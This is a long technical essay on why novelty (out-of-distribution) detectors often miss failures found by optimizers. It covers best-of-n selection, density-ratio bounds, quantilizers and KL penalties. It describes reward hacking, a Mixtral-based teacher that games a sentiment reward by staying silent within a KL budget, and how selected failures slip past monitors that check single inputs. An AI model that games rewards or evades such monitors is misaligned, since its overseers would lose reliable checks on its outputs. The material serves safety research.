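# Optimizer-found failures on inputs that look familiar

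## What novelty detection measures and why optimizers are expected to trigger it

Novelty detection, also known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, guards a machine-learning system by measuring how much each input differs from the training data and raising an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Engineers use it because learned systems tend to do well on data like their training data and to fail, often without any outward sign, on data unlike it. The same alarm might also catch errors that optimization finds. A process that searches for high scores tends to find cases where a trained system or its reward signal is wrong, and the alarm should sound if those cases look unlike the training data, though how different they look is disputed.

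In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put such an alarm in front of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The alarm measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It sounds when any of these is extremely high or low compared with the training images. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of the test images. The alarm sounded on about a fifth of those, and on about 19% of the images that the network read correctly, so on this test it was barely more likely to sound when the network was wrong than when it was right.

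When the team added random noise to the images, the alarm flagged practically all of them and missed no errors, though at the mildest noise level the network still read about two thirds of the flagged images correctly. But one kind of blur, at medium strength, nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, and the alarm still flagged only about 19% of images, the same as with clean ones. Presumably that blur barely changed the four measurements.

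An alarm can do far better when novelty is what causes the system to fail. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that taxis by camera, using a vision network trained only on clear mornings. In heavy weather the network's estimates went wrong, and an alarm stopped the plane. Over 80% of the stopped runs would otherwise have ended in failure. However, they had set the alarm's threshold using 100 runs from the same mix of weather, so they already had examples of the conditions that would cause trouble.

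An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score highest, such as a training algorithm, a planner, or a best-of-n sampler, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the best-scoring one. The *training distribution* $p$ describes how likely each input or situation was to appear in training. Its *support* is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely, and a failure on one of these is an *in-support failure*. When inputs vary continuously, any single input has probability zero, so we instead use *density*, the probability per unit of volume around a point.

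A novelty alarm sounds when an input's novelty score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary, training-like inputs that set it off, and its *catch rate* is the share of failures that do. Lowering $t$ raises both, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. An alarm that sounded on a random 19% of all inputs would catch 19% of failures, which is about the share the runway alarm caught on clean images.

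Dario and colleagues also distinguish the training distribution from the model scope, their term for the inputs that the model gets right. A novelty detector tests whether an input falls outside the training distribution, but its user needs to know whether the input falls outside the model scope. The two overlap only partly, since a model gets some novel inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong.

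### Four senses of "familiar"

The claim that optimizers find failures on unfamiliar inputs can mean at least four things, depending on what counts as familiar. A familiar input may be one that lies inside the support of the training distribution. This is a weak condition, since the support of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution includes every possible image. It may be one that has high density under the training distribution. It may be one that lies close to the training data in the model's features, the internal numbers that a network computes from its input. Or it may be one that looks ordinary to a person.

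An input can have high probability density and still look nothing like the distribution's samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, consider a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on uniform mid-grey, in which every pixel value varies independently. The plain grey image lies in the support and has the highest density of any image, but the samples all look like static, and anyone who had looked through a thousand of them would immediately pick out the grey image as the odd one. This is because the probability of landing in a region is density times volume, and a space of many dimensions has almost no volume near the centre. Samples gather instead in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, where $\sigma$ is the spread of one pixel value and $d$ is the number of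 values. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, that distance is about $55\sigma$. The shell is the distribution's *typical set*, the inputs whose negative log-density, $-\log p(x)$, is close to its average, the entropy.

An input can also look unusual to a person but not in the model's features, or the reverse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then gave it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and a detector based on feature distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random training-class image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (This percentage is the AUROC, or area under the ROC curve.) Adversarial images look normal to a person, but an attacker has altered them imperceptibly to fool a classifier.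 In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) detected 95.8% of one strong kind from the features alone, at a 5% false-alarm rate. So a person's report that a failure "looked normal" does not establish whether a detector would have flagged it.

### Three families of detector

A density detector fits a generative model to the training inputs and flags new inputs that the model assigns a low probability density $p(x)$. This is the most literal form of novelty detection, but it can fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several such models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to their own training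 pictures. For one model, the average gap was about one bit per pixel value, or some 3,000 bits per image.

The grey image suggests a remedy, which Nalisnick and colleagues tried in 2019: flag inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. For a batch of $M$ inputs and a model with entropy $H$, their alarm sounds when

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)\;-\;H\right| > \epsilon .$$

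They also showed that the guarantee does not cover a source of inputs whose typical set lies wholly inside the model's own, so the test may miss such a source. An optimizer that only picks among typical inputs would be one example.

Li and colleagues raise a more general objection to density. Whether $x$ came from some other source $q$ depends on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone does not determine. When $q$ describes an optimizer's choices, this *density ratio* is how many times likelier the input is under those choices than under the training distribution. Computing it requires knowing which inputs the optimizer tends to choose, and training data alone do not contain this information.

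Feature-distance detectors work inside the guarded network. The standard score, from Lee and colleagues, uses $f(x)$, the values in the last layer before the output. From the training data one computes the mean $\mu_c$ of these values for each class $c$, and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary and vary together. Then

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

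This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features hardly vary, and an input is flagged as novel when $M(x)$ is low. The plain score caught 54.5% of house-number images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adjusting the input slightly and using several layers raised that to 96.4%. The weakness is that the features that matter depend on the kind of novel image. Li and colleagues gained over ten points of AUROC on average by keeping only the most informative features for a given set of new images, but the best choice for one set did worse on others.

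The third family reads the classifier's confidence. A classifier gives each class a number $z_c$ and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

This method flags an input when the classifier's confidence in its predicted label is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using that confidence score for two separate tasks, detecting errors and detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits tended to get even higher confidence. A low score indicates doubt about the label, so an ordinary photograph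 with two objects in it can score low, while an input that the model confidently mislabels will score high. Some engineers train an ensemble of networks and use their disagreement as another measure of uncertainty.

Published figures for these detectors can be misread because one common measure, FPR@95, has two opposite definitions. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of normal inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of novel ones. Li, Lu and colleagues define it as the share of novel inputs that the detector misses when it passes 95% of normal ones. They report an average above 60% for confidence-based scores on image classifiers, which means that these scores catch fewer than 40% of novel inputs on average when they wrongly flag 5% of normal ones.

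### What optimization adds

In nearly all these tests, a researcher chose the novel inputs, such as images of house numbers, images of dogs, or noise. An optimizer chooses inputs by their score, and the main worry is two kinds of failure.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over training while the true reward stayed near zero. The reward signal fails in such a case, so a novelty detector would have to inspect the model's answers rather than the questions. The surface features of the answers did change a lot.

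*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the intended one in training. This can happen even if the reward was correct throughout. The difference appears only in situations where the two goals lead to different behavior.

In each case, a *proxy* stands in for what the designers wanted. Goodhart's law is the tendency of proxies to fail when they are optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this with a true goal $G(s)$ and a proxy $M(s)$ over possible states $s$. It models optimization in the simplest way, as keeping only the states where $M(s) \geq c$ for some threshold $c$, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which proxies fail.

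The regressional effect comes from noise. If the proxy is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal, then selecting for high $M$ selects for both high $G$ and lucky noise, so $G is lower than $M$ suggests. The extremal effect occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted a straight line to a short stretch of a curve, or because the relation itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low beyond the speeds it was built for. In the causal effect, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises the metric by altering grades, which doesn't improve learning. The adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals, like the breeders in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India who raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. *The Strong,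 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that this scheme does not fully formalise the problem, and the scheme is best treated as a classification of mechanisms.

The argument for novelty detection rests on the extremal effect. Training corrects a model where there are data, so its errors should be small there and larger elsewhere. An optimizer that exploits errors will therefore leave the region the data cover, and a detector that flags inputs outside that region will catch it. The first step is doubtful, because training makes errors small *on average* over the training distribution, and they can still be large on a small part of it.

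The regressional effect can occur entirely among ordinary states, because noise is already present there and selection only has to pick the states where it happens to be favourable. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. The forum post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* ties that claim to unconstrained optimization, which leaves open the option of optimizing less. The two remaining mechanisms may or may not involve unfamiliar states. An altered grade, for example, looks like any other grade.

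The severity of regressional failures depends on the noise. With normally distributed noise they are mild, because harder selection still improves the goal on average, though by less than the proxy suggests. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the error grows heavier than the tail of the goal, making huge errors more common than huge successes.

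The point also applies beyond toy models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized against an imperfect learned reward model and found that performance under a stronger reward model eventually fell. This happened with reinforcement learning, which changes the model that produces the answers and so can lead to new kinds of answers. It also happened with best-of-n sampling, which leaves that model unchanged and only selects among answers it could already give. If the reward model was trained on that model's answers to the same questions, any failure that best-of-n finds is an in-support failure, and an alarm that sounds only outside the support will miss it. An alarm based on density or feature distance might still sound, depending on how unusual the selected answers are.

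## How selection reaches rare failures without leaving the training distribution

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest optimizer to analyse, because it only chooses among inputs that the training distribution $p$ has already produced. (An "input" here is whatever the alarm inspects, so for an alarm that guards a reward model it is a language model's answer.) Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs drawn from $p$ are failures, and that the proxy wrongly scores all of them above everything else. One failure among the $n$ draws is then enough to win. A single draw misses the failures with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so

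$$P(\text{the best of } n \text{ is a failure}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, or one failure in 10,000, a developer who tests 1,000 random inputs will find no failures about 90% of the time. But the best of 10,000 draws is a failure about 63% of the time, and with 46,000 draws this rises to 99%. These failures are all in-support because every draw comes from $p$.

A large number of queries can expose rare failures even without an optimizer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but note that a failure may still appear first in real use because there are so many more real queries. If query $i$ produces the bad behavior with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad output is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output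 Distributions* (2026) applies the $n$th-power form of this formula to the chance that the riskiest of $n$ unseen queries exceeds a given level of risk. Selection is worse than volume alone. In ordinary use, one failure in 10,000 outputs leaves 9,999 good ones, but best-of-n discards those and returns the failure.

Rare failures are partly predictable. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce the bad behavior, instead of recording only whether it did so once, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Someone has to specify the bad behavior in advance to make this kind of forecast.

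The formula also holds only if failures outscore everything else. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a case in which failures only tie with successes. They had language models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a set of unit tests, then checked the accepted programs against a much more thorough set. For any one task, the chance that an accepted program is wrong equals the share of wrong programs among those that pass, and more attempts do not change it. But tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and programs that pass their tests are more often wrong. When the team assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. The models had not been altered, so the wrong programs were all ones they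 would sometimes write anyway.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Let $q$ be the distribution of the inputs that best-of-n returns. Give each input $x$ a rank $u$, the share of draws from $p$ that score no higher than $x$, and ignore ties. For $x$ to win, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ draws could be the winner. The density ratio is therefore

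$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = n\,u^{\,n-1},$$

which is never more than $n$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the inputs that the optimizer returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) works it out as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

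For $n = 10{,}000$ this is about 8.2 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

| Draws | Chance that the best is a failure, if $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 | 10.5 |

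Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a fair coin flipped $n$ times, where selection prefers heads. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when repeats among the $n$ draws are unlikely. For 10,000 draws, each possible outcome should have a probability well below one in 100 million, which is usually true of photographs and long answers.

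The divergence grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $n$. Increasing $n$ from 100 draws to 10,000 makes failure about sixty times more likely but adds less than five nats to the divergence.

### What a threshold on single inputs leaves open

Suppose we add a novelty alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate, and neither failure nor the proxy's score is related to the novelty score. Failures then set off the alarm as often as other inputs do, 1% of the time. If someone runs best-of-10,000 10,000 times, about 6,300 of the results will be failures, and the alarm will catch about 63 of them. Raising $n$ produces more failures but leaves the catch rate at 1%, because selection makes failures more common among the results without changing what they look like.

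Real failures may well be related to novelty. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{catch rate} = \text{false-alarm rate}\times\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{flagged})}{\varepsilon},$$

where the probabilities are those under $p$. To catch half of the failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector needs failures to be 50 times as common among flagged inputs as among inputs in general. That is a strong association, though not an impossible one.

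Even a good detector becomes less effective if the optimizer can discard flagged inputs and keep drawing. A detector that catches 90% of failures reduces $\varepsilon$ from 0.0001 to about 0.00001 among the inputs it passes. An optimizer that draws ten times as many inputs will return a failure about as often as before.

A more general guarantee comes from the density ratio. Let $C$ be its largest value, and let $F$ be the set of failures. Then

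$$P_q(F)=\int_F \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx\;\le\; C\int_F p(x)\,dx \;=\; C\,\varepsilon .$$

Failures are at most $C$ times as likely under the optimizer as in training. For best-of-100, this bound is 1%, almost exactly the true figure. For best-of-10,000, it is 100%, which gives no protection. The bound holds for every optimizer and every set of failures, so we can use it without knowing what the failures look like. It also holds for average loss, as long as the loss is never negative.

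A threshold on single inputs restricts which inputs the optimizer may return, but not how often it may return each one, so it does not limit $C$. An optimizer that finds a single familiar-looking failure and returns it every time will never set off the alarm, even though its density ratio at that point is $1/p(x)$, or infinite if inputs vary continuously. The one technical exception is when the possible inputs are discrete, such as texts. An alarm that blocks everything with probability below $\tau$ then limits $C$ to $1/\tau$. But if ordinary answers each have probability around $10^{-40}$, $\tau$ must be lower still to let them through, so the limit is above $10^{40}$ and therefore useless.

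### Why low average error is not enough

The same reasoning applies to a learned reward model that is accurate on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error by the mean squared difference $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ between its scores and the true rewards, averaged over the answers that a language model normally gives. They then ask about *regret*, the amount of true reward lost compared with some better way of answering. For best-of-N they prove that there are cases where the regret is at least of the order of

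$$\sqrt{N\cdot\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}\,,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The loss in these cases comes from answers that the language model rarely gives and the reward model overrates, and a large $N$ brings them into the sample.

The running example shows why the square root appears. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, where it gives a full point to an answer worth nothing. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, which would normally look excellent. With $N = 10{,}000$, the expression above equals 1, so the loss is on the order of one full point.

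A cleverer selection rule can't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues show that for any method there are cases where the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}$. $C^\star$ bounds the *average* density ratio of the better way of answering, so the guarantee gets worse as good answers become rarer in the model's normal output. Best-of-N can do worse than this bound because $N$ controls both how many good answers are available and how many overrated ones are.

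One alternative to best-of-N also draws $N$ answers, but picks among them at random, with weights proportional to how far each score exceeds a cutoff. This keeps the density ratio below about $R_{\max}/\beta$ however large $N$ becomes, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\beta$ is a caution setting. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the alternative's accuracy levelled off without falling. A developer who looks only at average accuracy may not anticipate such a decline. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds that a reward model's accuracy alone can fail to reveal how much damage optimization will do.

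### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built an optimizer around a limit on the density ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks at random from the top share $q$ instead of taking the best one. (This $q$ is a number, unlike the distribution $q(x)$ above.) Each action in the top share becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before and every other action gets probability zero, apart from an adjustment for an action that straddles the cutoff. So $C = 1/q$, and for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

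$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm gets a higher proxy score.

In the running example, a 0.01-quantilizer picks a failure exactly 1% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 0.995% of the time. The rates are similar because best-of-n also limits the density ratio, to $n$. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes returning the best of several samples from a generative model as a naive way to quantilize. Best-of-n becomes dangerous when someone keeps raising $n$, whereas a quantilizer's designer fixes $q$ based on how much extra risk is acceptable.

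The limit applies to rare successes too. If a brilliant solution has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it on each try. According to the same essay, a model that imitates a good person and samples only once is very unlikely to take over the world and, for the same reason, very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry problems.

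*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization's guarantee holds. It splits the true reward into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part, about which the designer knows only that it is not too bad on average in the demonstrations. If the hidden part can bring large losses but only limited gains, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can also bring unlimited gains, huge gains may cancel out huge losses in the average, and a quantilizer might keep the losses and drop the gains. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

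Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so the ordinary optimizer learned to lean and fall over. In another, the optimizer collected pinball points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, one quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball, one of those two, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are a weak test of the theory.

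Repeated decisions are a further problem, as MIRI notes. A 0.1-quantilizer that acts ten times can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the limit on each step gives little protection against harm that requires all ten actions.

### Testing single inputs and testing batches

An overseer who can't redesign the optimizer might still try to detect a large density ratio from its outputs. Suppose the failures in the running example all contain an odd phrase that appears in one training input in 10,000, and only in failures. Under best-of-10,000, the phrase appears in about 63% of outputs. If the overseer already suspects this phrase, they don't need a batch of outputs. An alarm that flags every input containing it catches all the failures at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

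The more realistic overseer does not know which feature matters, and might want to watch a million features, each as rare as this one. Flagging single inputs then doesn't work, because an ordinary input has about 100 of the million features, so nearly every input would set off the alarm. Counting features over a batch works much better. In an ordinary batch of 100 inputs, the chance that a given feature appears five or more times is less than one in a trillion, and the chance that any of the million does is less than one in a million. The optimizer's batch would contain the odd phrase about 63 times.

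This advantage holds only if the batch consists of outputs that the optimizer *selected*, since the 10,000 candidates behind each output are an ordinary sample from $p$ and would pass any test. The failures must also share something that the test measures. The typicality test described earlier, for instance, would miss failures of ordinary density. A test of the proxy's own score would detect a shift every time, but successes would also trigger it because the optimizer selects for high scores. Finally, if a single failure is catastrophic, an alarm that comes after 100 outputs can be too late.

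*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the KL divergence between two policies, or rules for choosing actions, as the evidence an observer could expect to gain about which one was acting, if the policy under suspicion really was the one acting. On this reading, 8.2 nats per output amounts to typical odds of about 3,700 to one from a single output. Those odds are for an observer who knows both distributions exactly, and an overseer with only the training data knows at most one of them.

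### Penalties that tie an optimizer to an imitator

Developers also use the KL divergence when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They often subtract a penalty that grows with the divergence between the new policy and a *base policy*, a model that predicts what people would write. They hope this will keep behavior that people would never show very unlikely. Cohen and colleagues argue that this can fail even when the penalty works as intended, because the base policy only imitates the people the developers trust.

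Part of the trouble is that closeness in KL divergence is not transitive. If a demonstrator never takes some action and an imitator gives it a small probability, training barely penalises the imitator, because it is trained to predict the actions the demonstrator does take. A new policy that takes the action exactly as often as the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. An optimizer can then raise that small probability. With a KL budget of $B$ nats, it can make certain any behavior that the base policy shows with probability $e^{-B}$. A behavior with a probability of one in 10,000 takes 9.2 nats.

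Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that applies Bayes' rule to all computable explanations of its data and favours the simple ones. For every explanation of how the demonstrator behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the reward. Both fit the data so far equally well, so the imitator must give the second some weight, and it gives more when the event and the reward are simpler to describe. An optimizer can wait for such an event and then act as the second explanation predicts. Its divergence from the imitator, in nats, depends on how long it takes to describe the reward, the event and the target score, but not on how long the optimizer continues afterwards. More demonstrations help only as simple events occur in them and stop being unprecedented, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

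In this theorem the dangerous moment is novel, so a novelty detector might flag it. But new simple events keep occurring, and most of them will be harmless.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. The optimizer played a teacher in a written conversation while the unmodified model played the student, and the teacher's reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Cohen and colleagues gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, instead of a penalty. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, apparently better than the teacher could reliably get by talking. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget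 on the same strategy, with moderate success.

Nearly all of the divergence from the base model came at the start. Once a conversation contains several silent turns, the base model itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. An alarm that scored each step by its probability under the base model would therefore have a brief chance to sound at the start and very little chance afterwards. With a total budget of 10 nats, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was more frequent in the longer ones.

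A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator was trained to imitate. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat one 89% of the time. The experiment shows that an optimizer with a small budget can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would be unlikely to show. It does not confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

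Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of explanations that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. Requests for help become rare over time, in the sense that the sum of their cubed probabilities is finite.

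No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a realistic scale, and no experiment has tested the proposal. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the explanations that matter.

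## Experiments that search for errors inside a known training distribution

An older view placed adversarial inputs outside the region that training data cover well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared an image classifier to a "Potemkin village" because it works on natural data but fails at points with low probability. They also explained why tiny changes can fool a classifier. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so small shifts across enough pixels can change the total a lot. An attack based on this idea caused a digit classifier to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

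This explanation works equally well however probable the altered image is, so it does not support the claim about low probability. Nobody could check that claim directly either, because nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs or handwritten digits. Later experimenters avoided this problem by making their own data from distributions they knew.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to classify points in a 500-dimensional space by their distance from the origin. Each point lay in a random direction, at a distance of either 1 or 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

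The researchers then searched for mistakes by moving a random point step by step in the direction that most increased the network's error. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original length to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

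These are all in-support failures, and a density detector could not find them even if it knew the training distribution perfectly, because the density is the same everywhere on a sphere. Any other score that depends only on the distribution has the same problem. A rotation can move any point on the sphere to any other without changing the distribution, so all points on the sphere must get the same score. A useful detector would have to use the trained network itself. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) takes this approach. It treats the errors as a sign of local overfitting and uses Bayesian methods, which track uncertainty about the network's weights.

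Errors can be so rare and yet so close to everything because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Pick any direction and call it north. The height of a random point above the equator is roughly normally distributed with a spread of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. Now suppose that a share $\mu$ of the sphere consists of errors. The arrangement that keeps them farthest from other points, on average, is a cap around the north pole. But there is so little area near the pole that even a tiny share forces the cap to reach down almost to the equator, where the other points are. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

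$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million. Even at one in $10^{20}$ it is only about 0.4. The bound holds for any model, whatever shape its errors take.

A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid,

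$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the 500 values were outside that range. On a typical inner point each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and the bad values cancel out. But a point that lies almost entirely along a direction with $\alpha_i = 1.2$ gives a sum near 1.2, and the network assigns it to the wrong sphere. Gilmer and colleagues put the error rate at about $10^{-20}$. Best-of-n sampling would need something like $10^{20}$ draws to find such a point, whereas their search took at most 1,000 steps.

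With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, this network learned a perfect boundary. But when another run started from a perfect boundary, further training lowered the average loss and brought errors back. This happened because the training objective rewards confidence on typical points and is barely affected by rare ones.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real data. The search found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59, whereas a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why a digit classifier's errors are that close, and the way networks learn must be part of the cause.

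### Small changes of camera and light

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used computer graphics to bring the test closer to real images. They rendered about 0.5 million pictures of 3D objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera: its position, the point it faces, which way is up, and its field of view. Another 11 describe each of up to four lights. They drew all of these numbers from fixed ranges, so they could tell whether a new picture was inside the training distribution by checking its numbers against those ranges.

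CMA-Search starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. It draws a batch of slightly different camera settings from a bell curve centered on the original settings, renders an image from each, and runs the network on it. If the network classifies them all correctly, the method moves and reshapes the bell curve toward the settings that came closest to causing an error, then draws again. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds.

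With ResNet18, a standard image network, the search found errors starting from 71% of the pictures by changing the camera position, with an average change of 1.83% of its range. Changing the lights produced errors from 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. For six other networks, the success rates ranged from 45% to 86% with the camera and from 25% to 65% with the lights. Each figure comes from sets of only 20 starting pictures, repeated ten times.

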